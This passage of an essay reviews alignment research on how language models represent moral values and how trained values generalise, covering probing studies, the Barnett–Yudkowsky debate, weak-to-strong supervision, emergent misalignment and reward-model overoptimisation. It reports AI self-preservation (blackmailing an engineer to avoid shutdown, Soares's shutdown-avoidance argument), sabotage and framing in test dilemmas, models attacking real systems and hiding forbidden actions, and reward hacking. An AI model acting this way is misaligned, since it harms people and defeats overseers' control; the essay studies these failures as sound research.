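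Physical facts provide a standard of comparison. In 2023, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark trained probes on Llama 2, a family of language models, to read where places are and when historical figures lived. Probes on the largest model located places they hadn't been trained on with an R² of about 0.9, which shows that the model had learned a rough map of the world from text alone.

*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) reports the most carefully controlled result for moral concepts. The study uses moral foundations theory, which divides moral concerns into six kinds: care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty. For each kind, Reblitz-Richardson paired each of 40 moral sentences with a neutral sentence of similar length, structure and topic, then trained a probe on 32 of the pairs to tell moral from neutral. The study used three small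 models trained only to predict text, not to be helpful or polite.

The six directions partly overlap. The cosine of the angle between two directions is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are at right angles. For these six it averaged about 0.26, which corresponds to an angle of about 75 degrees. Six non-moral concepts treated in the same way averaged 0.013, almost exactly a right angle. So the model separates the six concerns instead of only detecting that a sentence is about morality. It also represents something they have in common, though that could be emotional force and not morality as such.

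The arrangement didn't fully match moral foundations theory, which puts care, fairness and liberty in one group and the other three concerns in another. The study found no sign of these groups, but the test was very weak. There are only ten ways to split six concerns into two groups of three, so even a perfect match would occur by chance one time in ten.

Reblitz-Richardson also trained probes on 300 dilemmas that each set two concerns against each other. In one, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following the rules would mean hours of agony. The probes distinguished dilemmas from matched neutral sentences 94.2% of the time. Each dilemma's direction lay partly in the plane spanned by the directions for its two concerns, 2.7 times as much as for mismatched pairs of concerns, but most of it lay outside that plane. Treating a dilemma as just the sum of its two concerns,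 such as care plus authority, therefore misses most of what the model represents.

None of these probes measures whether a model judges an action to be right or wrong. A model can detect that a sentence involves a conflict between care and authority without representing whether the nurse did the right thing. The physical probes passed a harder test because they had to predict a latitude, which anyone can check on a map. Detecting that a sentence is about care is more like detecting that it is about geography. The single direction that identifies the better answer in a reward model is closer to such a judgment, but that model had already been trained on human preferences.

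Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, studied 14 larger models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, using more natural text. They found directions for five moral concerns by comparing the models' average activity on different kinds of scenario, including control scenarios that break a social convention but no moral rule. They then tested the directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled by moral concern, without showing the models the labels. The directions separated the posts roughly as the labels did. Models that had learned only to predict text already had this structure, and later training changed parts of it.

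Yu and colleagues also tested whether the models use these directions, since a probe can detect information that doesn't affect a network's output. They added each direction to the model's activity while it was running, a technique called steering, and the model's moral judgments shifted in the expected way. This is better evidence than a probe alone that the representation affects the model's output.

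Two other studies use the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values, which arranges values in a circle. Neighbours such as benevolence and concern for all people are compatible, while values on opposite sides, such as benevolence and power, tend to conflict. *Steering Geometry* (2026) found that the directions for these values fit the circle better in larger and newer families of models. With the steering methods that best captured the circle, steering towards one value more consistently strengthened its neighbours and weakened its opposites. *BACH-V* (2026) found that a probe for one value responded more strongly to text about that value than to text about others, both in abstract definitions and in concrete events and decisions. Steering also changed how models interpreted the events and what they decided.

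This is fairly good evidence for Wentworth's current claim that networks trained on human text form simple representations of the things people care about. It is also some evidence against the view that value concepts will be alien to networks, at least those that learn from human writing. But *Steering Geometry* also found that the fit to the circle was weaker in models trained to follow instructions, which is a concern because those are the models people use.

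On the imaginary island, a model could have separate, perfectly readable directions for what Ana says, what she does and what she would endorse after long thought, and we would still have to choose which one to count as her values. Probes for care and fairness don't show which of these a model has learned, because the labels come from how people, or other language models, classify sentences. Testing this would require cases where what people say differs from what they endorse on reflection, and an independent way to find out what they endorse.

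### Knowing and caring

Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* uses the success of language models to reassess older warnings about AI. Yudkowsky had written about someone wishing to get their mother away from a burning building, and how a genie could grant the wish by throwing her out of it. In a 2017 talk, his colleague Nate Soares described the enchanted broom in *Fantasia*, which floods a room while filling a cauldron, as a fairly realistic picture of AI. Barnett reads these as warnings that it would be hard even to specify what people want.

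GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, seemed to Barnett to make that much easier. Its answers about which outcomes were good were almost as reliable as an average person's, and anyone could consult it. Barnett claims that the earlier writers expected no usable specification of human values to exist until it was too late, and that one nearly existed already. He doesn't accuse them of thinking that a superintelligence would fail to understand people.

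In a comment on the essay, Yudkowsky said that at no time since 1996 had he thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what people would approve of. He said the hard part is getting a system to *prefer* what people value. He argued that the complexity of values makes this harder, because there is much more than one bit to get right. In his view, better predictions help only in the way that smoother ball bearings would help someone build a perpetual motion machine.

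One commenter framed Barnett's case in terms of program length. If a language model knows what is good, then "ask the language model what is good" is a very short specification of human values. A critic replied that "dial a random phone number and ask whoever picks up" is just as short, and that nobody thinks it solves the problem. The comparison isn't quite fair, because a stranger wouldn't know the situation and would be too slow to advise on every decision, while a language model could be part of the system and have the same information. But the critic is right that a short specification isn't necessarily a good one.

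A more technical objection is that a good world model makes *everything* in it easy to specify. In the island model, what Ana says in front of the neighbours takes as few bits to pick out as what she would endorse. A small K(V|W) therefore doesn't favour the right values unless they are also simpler to specify than the wrong ones, and "say whatever people will approve of" could well be simpler than "do what people would endorse on reflection".

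Part of the disagreement comes from using "human values" to mean different things. Barnett mostly means the judgments people give when asked, and language models are good at those. Yudkowsky and Soares mean something closer to what people would want if they knew more and thought longer, in a form that stays reliable when a very powerful system pursues it. Soares doubts that ordinary people could write this down directly, so he isn't very impressed when a model matches their answers to everyday dilemmas. Barnett replies that a standard human judgment can't meet is unreasonably high, and higher than the one in the burning building story, where the wisher's own judgments would have been enough.

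The two sides also disagree about whether current models care about anything. Barnett, in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, accepts that GPT-4 might predict human morality without caring about it, but finds it more plausible that its good behaviour generalises naturally, as one would expect of a person. Another commenter asks what evidence could show that a model is "only predicting", given that developers can change its behaviour by training it. A third thinks language models already care about people's preferences in some sense, but not robustly, since users can still talk them out of their rules.

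Barnett seems right that a machine-readable source of ordinary moral judgment is useful and arrived sooner than many people expected. His critics also seem right that we can't infer much from its existence about what a system will do with it. The remaining disagreement is partly about evidence. If good behaviour generalises naturally, it should hold up in situations unlike those in training, but if a model has learned only what its trainers approve of, we would expect it to fail where they would approve of something they don't actually want.

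## How far trained values carry over to new situations

A robot that fetches umbrellas in a café has to learn how to find and carry them, and whose umbrellas it may take. Suppose its owners move it to a hospital, where the floors are slippery and patients leave their umbrellas with a porter. The robot might adapt to the floors within minutes but treat the porter's umbrellas as free for anyone to use. Or it might recognize at once that the umbrellas belong to the patients but fall because it hasn't adapted to the slippery floors.

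AI researchers disagree about which kind of failure to expect. They usually describe the question in terms of capabilities (skills such as predicting, planning and writing code) and alignment (here, acting on what people want).

### Whether skills outrun values

In a 2022 essay, Soares argues that capabilities generalise further than alignment. He says that many kinds of training teach a system the same lessons about reasoning accurately and planning well, because those lessons rest on a simple logical structure. But good reasoning is useful for any goal, and he sees nothing comparable that would make a system's goal match what people want.

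Soares also expects competence to undo earlier training. Developers might train a system to let people switch it off and find that it complies in every test. Once it can plan well enough, it may work out that a shutdown would stop it from achieving almost anything else, and start to avoid being shut down.

Soares's main analogy, like Yudkowsky's, is the evolution of human preferences. People who learn about genes often want more accurate beliefs, but they don't start eating purely to reproduce. One weakness of the analogy is that our ancestors had no concept of a gene that selection could have tied their motives to, whereas a language model already has some concept of what people want before developers start to shape its behavior. Soares accepts that developers have a better chance than natural selection, since they can foresee the problem. He also admits that his view is hard to test, because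 he expects systems to do well on moral questions until shortly before their values fail.

Optimists argue that values carry over further to new situations than skills do. A reward model is often only a small addition to a language model, and judging an outcome is usually easier than bringing it about. A network that learns to predict text also learns about values with almost no extra training, because people write about them constantly.

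The small size of the addition shows that values take little extra description once the language model exists, but the scores may still be inaccurate on unfamiliar answers. Checking a sudoku is clearly easier than solving it, because the rules for checking are short and known. But judging a plan for draining a marsh requires knowing how it will affect the fish, the neighbours and the water supply, which may take nearly as much skill as making the plan. Learning from text is evidence that networks can predict and represent values, but not that they will adopt them.

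Optimists add that a system can treat anything it is unsure about as bad, which is simpler than planning well under uncertainty. This would help, but the robot can't be cautious in the hospital until it detects that the hospital differs from the café.

I think a better reason to expect skills to carry over further than values is that feedback corrects a robot's mistakes about ice but not its mistaken values. Suppose a network learned from unrepresentative data that answers to problems with logarithms nearly always begin with a 2. When it later helps to design a bridge, the wrong logarithm makes other figures inconsistent, or the simulated bridge falls down. A system that wants the bridge to stand has a reason to find the mistake. Now suppose flawed ratings taught a system to be kind and also to make people depend on it. The system may notice the second desire, but acting on it causes no failure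 like the bridge's collapse, so whether the system tries to remove it depends on what else it wants.

This argument is about *having* values, while the optimists mostly argue about *judging* them, so both could be right. The asymmetry is weaker when people monitor the system, because users complain and developers retrain it. It matters most for a system that acts for a long time without supervision.

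A related argument, though too strong as stated, is that almost any training rewards competence. If developers meant to train a network on weather records but loaded Spanish Wikipedia by mistake, the network would still learn a great deal, but a careless mistake in data about kindness could teach the wrong value. Some training does reduce competence. De la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, found that fine-tuning a language model on answers written by a different model can lower its score on GPQA, a test of hard science questions.

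A bias towards simple rules helps a network learn the physical world more than it helps it learn human values. The simplest rule that predicts the physical world contains a good description of that world, but the simplest rule that fits people's ratings includes whatever pleases the raters. A system that sincerely cared about people might score slightly worse in training, for instance if it spent time considering whether ten million calculus problems were worth solving. How much this matters depends on how large and systematic the errors in the training signal are.

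Some new situations may have no right answer under existing values. Suppose someone invents a machine that copies umbrellas atom by atom, and the woman in the café copies the owner's umbrella without asking and leaves with the copy. He still has the original and has lost nothing. The rule that multiplies taking, ownership and lack of consent can't be applied until people decide who owns the copy. A physicist could predict the copy's weight without any such decision. Some of the difference in how well values and skills carry over may therefore come from gaps in the values themselves, which no learner could fill by generalising better.

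### Learning from a weaker teacher

In 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI ran an early experiment that put preferences and skills side by side. They wanted to know how people might train systems more capable than themselves, and used a small language model to stand in for the people. The small model learned a task from correct answers and then labelled new examples, making many mistakes. A much larger model learned the task from those labels. Burns and colleagues measured how much of the gap between the two models the larger one recovered:

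(student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher),

where the ceiling is the larger model's accuracy after training on correct answers. If the teacher scores 60%, the ceiling is 90% and the student reaches 75%, the student has recovered half the gap.

| Task | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions | about half, for GPT-4 with a teacher at the level of GPT-2 |
| The same, with a method that favours confident answers | nearly 80% |
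| Chess puzzles | almost none with the weakest teachers, over 40% with some stronger ones |
| Which chatbot answer people prefer | about 10%, rarely over 20% |

Results were worst for preferences, which looks like evidence for Soares. But some of the language questions were about ethics, so the results don't divide neatly into values and skills. The larger model may have done well on the language questions because it already had concepts that matched them, such as whether a review is favourable, but no concept that matched the tastes of OpenAI's raters so closely. Results improved when the model first trained on the conversations without being told which answers people preferred, as we would expect if this explanation is right.

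The experiment also tested only whether a model could predict preferences, and GPT-4 is now an old model. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has since had Claude search for better ways to use weak models as teachers. *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a follow-up on ten kinds of misconduct, such as deception and violating people's privacy. For all ten, Claude found training methods that improved models' scores on the relevant benchmarks without making the models less capable. The follow-up tested conduct and not just prediction, but its benchmarks cover much less than the range of new situations a model could face.

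### How bad conduct spreads

Some surprising evidence about how values generalise comes from training models on bad conduct. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which ordinary programming requests were answered with insecure code, without warning the user. They then asked the model about other subjects, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On a selected set of these questions, it gave harmful answers about 20% of the time, including some in which AI enslaves humanity. The original model almost never did.

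Researchers call this **emergent misalignment**. It did not appear when the users in the training examples asked for the same insecure code for a computer security class. The model had apparently generalised from the ill will that the original examples implied.

The original training data fits at least two rules, writing insecure code and acting maliciously in general. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) investigated why networks learn the broad rule. They built new datasets that produced general misalignment more reliably, and found that models fine-tuned on different datasets represented it with the same direction in their internal activity.

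There is also a direction for the narrow rule, which a network can learn if researchers add a penalty for drifting away from the original model's answers. Without the penalty, training favours the broad rule, which achieves a lower loss on the training data, is more robust to small disturbances to the network, and has more influence on how the network predicts ordinary text. In a preregistered survey, experts failed to predict that narrow training would have such broad effects.

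The imaginary island shows how changing a model's conduct on every subject can be easier than changing it on one. Suppose a network acts on Ana's list of 64 verdicts, and new training requires the opposite verdict in three situations. Reversing only those three takes about 15 bits, because the learner has to specify which three they are. But about two of the other 15 residents will happen to disagree with Ana on all three, and switching to one of their lists takes only 4 bits. A learner biased toward short descriptions will switch, which will also change about 30 of the other 61 verdicts.

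Soligo and colleagues' result suggests that real networks learn something like these ready-made lists from text, and that fine-tuning often switches between them instead of editing one. Owain Evans, who worked on the original experiment, has a similar explanation, summarised in Zershaaneh Qureshi's interview notes. Fine-tuning sometimes changes which character the model plays, even when every training example looks harmless by itself. Developers therefore can't prevent the problem just by checking examples one at a time.

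So a network's inductive bias over values favours changes that are simple given what the network already represents, which aren't necessarily small changes. Good conduct might spread in the same way, which would be encouraging. But the broad rule in these experiments is roughly to act like a stereotyped villain, and the corresponding simple rule for good conduct might be to act like a stereotyped hero. A network following that rule might not weigh honesty against kindness as people would after careful thought.

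Later studies disagree about how dependable the effect is. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), it occurs in models of many families and sizes, even when fine-tuning can change the network only in a very restricted way. But changing the judge or cut-off used to score the same answers substantially changes the measured amount, and the usual score doesn't always separate misalignment from a general loss of ability, since a model that has become worse at everything will also give more bad advice.

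*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found the effect more brittle than earlier work implied. Answer length in the training data largely explained why a few good examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost at once. When researchers matched the lengths, they could repeatedly make the same model misaligned and then aligned again. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that fine-tuning permanently gives a model a new character.

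Other evidence supports the claim that networks prefer the broad rule. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the training schedule to look for a solution that fitted the narrow data equally well but left the model better behaved elsewhere, and found no strong example. They could also use the network's activity on a question before fine-tuning to predict how well aligned the fine-tuned model's answer would be, so at least part of the pattern existed before fine-tuning.

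Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue that standard tests can't establish that a widely used system is safe. The broad and narrow solutions illustrate this, because testing them on programming would show little difference between them. Researchers discovered the broad solution only because they asked about something other than programming.

### Training on reasons

If networks generalise from the motives that examples imply, teaching good motives might work better than listing good actions. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea on a failure Anthropic had reported in 2025. Models from several companies had sometimes done serious harm in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down.

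At the time, nearly all of Claude's training in good conduct consisted of conversations. Its good conduct didn't carry over to the dilemmas, where it read emails and used software on its own. Kutasov and colleagues think Claude fell back on patterns from its original training text, which includes a lot of science fiction about dangerous AI. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the dilemma wasn't named Claude.

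Researchers fine-tuned a model in several ways and measured how often it took the harmful option in dilemmas about blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Additional training | Harmful choices |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, in which the AI declines to do harm (30 million tokens) | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, in which it also reasons about its values | about 3% |
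| The same, with more data (85 million tokens) | about 1% |
| Advice to people who face dilemmas of their own (3 million tokens) | about 1% |

The AI acted well in every example, so the fall from 15% to 3% came from how it explained its actions. The advice data contain no cases in which the AI itself faces temptation, yet they worked as well as a dataset 28 times the size that closely resembled the test. The quality of the advice mattered a lot. Claude had revised each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without that revision, the rate of harmful choices was 19%.

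A low score on these dilemmas could just mean that the model has learned to handle this kind of test, so Kutasov and colleagues also ran automated audits that cover a wider range of misconduct. Training on cases like the test did not improve the audit results, but the model trained on advice had the best overall score. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, showed the same problem with training on cases like the test. It had been trained on such dilemmas and almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on them.

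Training on documents also worked. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on texts about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave admirably, and its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. The stories were not about blackmail, and many described ordinary difficult conversations. Models that remembered the constitution better also tended to blackmail less. But the models still gave different answers about what Claude believes and what they themselves believe, a small example of the gap between representing values and adopting them.

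These results are good evidence that trained values can generalise, but weaker evidence about why they do. One plausible explanation is that reasons supply the intermediate steps of a judgment, and such steps help networks learn other rules, such as parity. Without reasons, a model has to infer from the refusals alone what the refused acts have in common. A stated reason, such as "this would mean using someone's private life to threaten them", provides part of the answer.

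De la Fuente and Conmy ran a small test that complicates this explanation. They fine-tuned a model with four billion parameters on mathematics problems with boxed final answers. The model then boxed 10.3% of its answers to questions on other subjects. When each training answer began with the sentence "I always put my final answer in \boxed{}", the figure rose to 94.5%. But a sentence saying only that the problem was one of a larger set also raised it, to 62.5%, and they can't explain why. Other irrelevant sentences had smaller effects, the weakest raising it to 21.5%. Some of the benefit of adding reasons may therefore have little to do with their content.

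Their test of a real value was more favourable. They trained some models on answers that explained a concern for animal suffering, and others on answers that made the same recommendations for purely practical reasons. On new questions, the models that had seen the concern explained expressed more of it. They also answered programming questions normally, without mentioning animals, so the value had spread only to relevant subjects.

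The documents a model is trained on beforehand can also determine which values it learns. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first trained models on documents about how they were meant to behave, then on examples of good conduct. Two models trained on different documents could end up with different values even when the examples were identical. One would expect this if the examples fit several sets of values and the inductive bias determines which set the model learns. It also means that developers can change this bias more easily than one built into a network's design.

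A later assessment from Anthropic, Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), is less optimistic than *Teaching Claude Why*. Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also mentions incidents outside the laboratory in which Claude and other AI models attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take.

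The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues show that well-chosen training can carry over to some very different tests, but they don't expect it to stop a model from learning to cheat in a training task that rewards cheating. Lindsey describes what usually happens across many kinds of training. I would give Lindsey's later account more weight on how reliable the methods are in practice, because real use presents a wider range of situations than any set of tests. The remaining difficulty, according to *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, is that developers can check whether a model behaves well in the cases they look at, but to trust it elsewhere they need to know that it does so for the right reasons.

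### Reward models away from their training data

The optimists' claim that judging generalises better than doing is a claim about reward models, and there is less evidence about these. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues selected training examples with a language model that checked whether the AI had declined to do harm, and the rate of harmful choices fell to 15%. Selecting examples with the reward model that Anthropic used to train Claude worked even less well. Kutasov and colleagues believe that the reward model, like Claude, was poor at recognising good conduct when an AI acts on its own.

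The judge and the actor both failed in this new situation, probably because both had trained mostly on conversations. This is evidence against the idea that judgment stays reliable where conduct fails. But it is a single observation about an older reward model, whose poor judgment Kutasov and colleagues inferred from the training results. Prediction alone may also carry over poorly, since training WorldPM on more votes from forum users did little to improve its predictions of other people's choices.

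A reward model can also have to score unfamiliar answers when the subject stays the same, because the system it trains searches for whatever scores well. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is a confident falsehood that the reward model scores above every good answer. This fault hardly matters when answers are chosen at random. But if the system writes ten answers and keeps the one with the highest score, it keeps a falsehood 1% of the time. If it writes 1,000 answers, it keeps a falsehood 63% of the time, and with 5,000 it almost always does.

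In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this effect at OpenAI. They used a large reward model in place of human judgment, trained smaller reward models on its verdicts, and then selected answers that the smaller ones scored highly. When they chose the best of many answers, the improvement in true quality roughly followed

d(α − βd),

where d measures how far the selected answers have moved from the system's ordinary ones, and α and β depend on the reward model. Quality rises until d reaches α/2β and then falls, and by α/β all the improvement is gone. The smaller reward model's own score keeps going up throughout. Larger reward models and more training data postponed the decline.

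People's judgments can also be exploited to some degree, as they are in advertising. A plan that someone happens to propose is easier to judge than one selected from millions for sounding good. The argument that judging is easier than doing is strongest when nobody is searching for the judge's mistakes, but training a system against a reward model is such a search.

### Comparing values and skills directly

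No published experiment seems to have trained a network on a value and a factual skill in matching ways, then tested both under the same change of situation. Most of the studies above test only values. Burns and colleagues compared preferences with chess and language questions, but the tasks differed in difficulty, familiarity to the model and noise in the answers.

De la Fuente and Conmy come closest, though they changed the later training rather than the situation. They started with two versions of a 32-billion-parameter model, which Li and colleagues had trained to answer in the spirit of a philosophy of impermanence. This training made the models less likely to commit self-interested misconduct, including murder, in fictional scenarios. It also lowered their GPQA scores, apparently because a different model had written the training answers.

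De la Fuente and Conmy then trained both versions further on the original model's own answers to harmless, unrelated questions. The GPQA scores recovered, but the misconduct came back. At the worst point, the version trained only on example answers had lost 88% of its improvement in conduct, compared with 39% for the version first trained on documents about the philosophy. Each version had only one training run, so the exact figures could easily change.

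Skills may seem to survive here where values don't because the comparison is uneven. The model already had its scientific knowledge before it was taught the philosophy, and the harmless answers came from that earlier model. Training on them could therefore have pulled the model back towards its original state in every respect, restoring the old skill and removing the new value. A newly taught skill might have faded just as quickly.

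The order of training also mattered. When de la Fuente and Conmy mixed the model's own harmless answers into the value training from the start, the model kept both most of its scientific ability and its better conduct. When they added the harmless answers only afterwards, its conduct got worse. Values may be less fragile than the 88% figure suggests if developers keep teaching them alongside everything else.

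It is less clear whether values survive the long reinforcement learning that now produces much of a model's competence. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of their documents lasted through such training and even grew, but the training tasks were meant to teach harmless conduct. Anthropic did not test whether the improvements in its study of ten kinds of misconduct last through extensive training on other tasks, and de la Fuente and Conmy leave the same test to future work.

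A fairer experiment could use two invented rules of equal length that are equally new to the network. One might describe how a fictional material bends under a load, and the other which favours the members of a fictional club owe one another. Researchers would teach both through conversations, with the same number of examples and the same amount of explanation, then have the network use software tools to design a shelf and organise a club dinner. They could run the experiment once without feedback and once with a simulated shelf that collapses when the design is wrong. If both rules carry over equally well without feedback, but with feedback the network recovers only from its mistakes about the material, the difference comes from the feedback the physical world provides rather than from the network's inductive bias.
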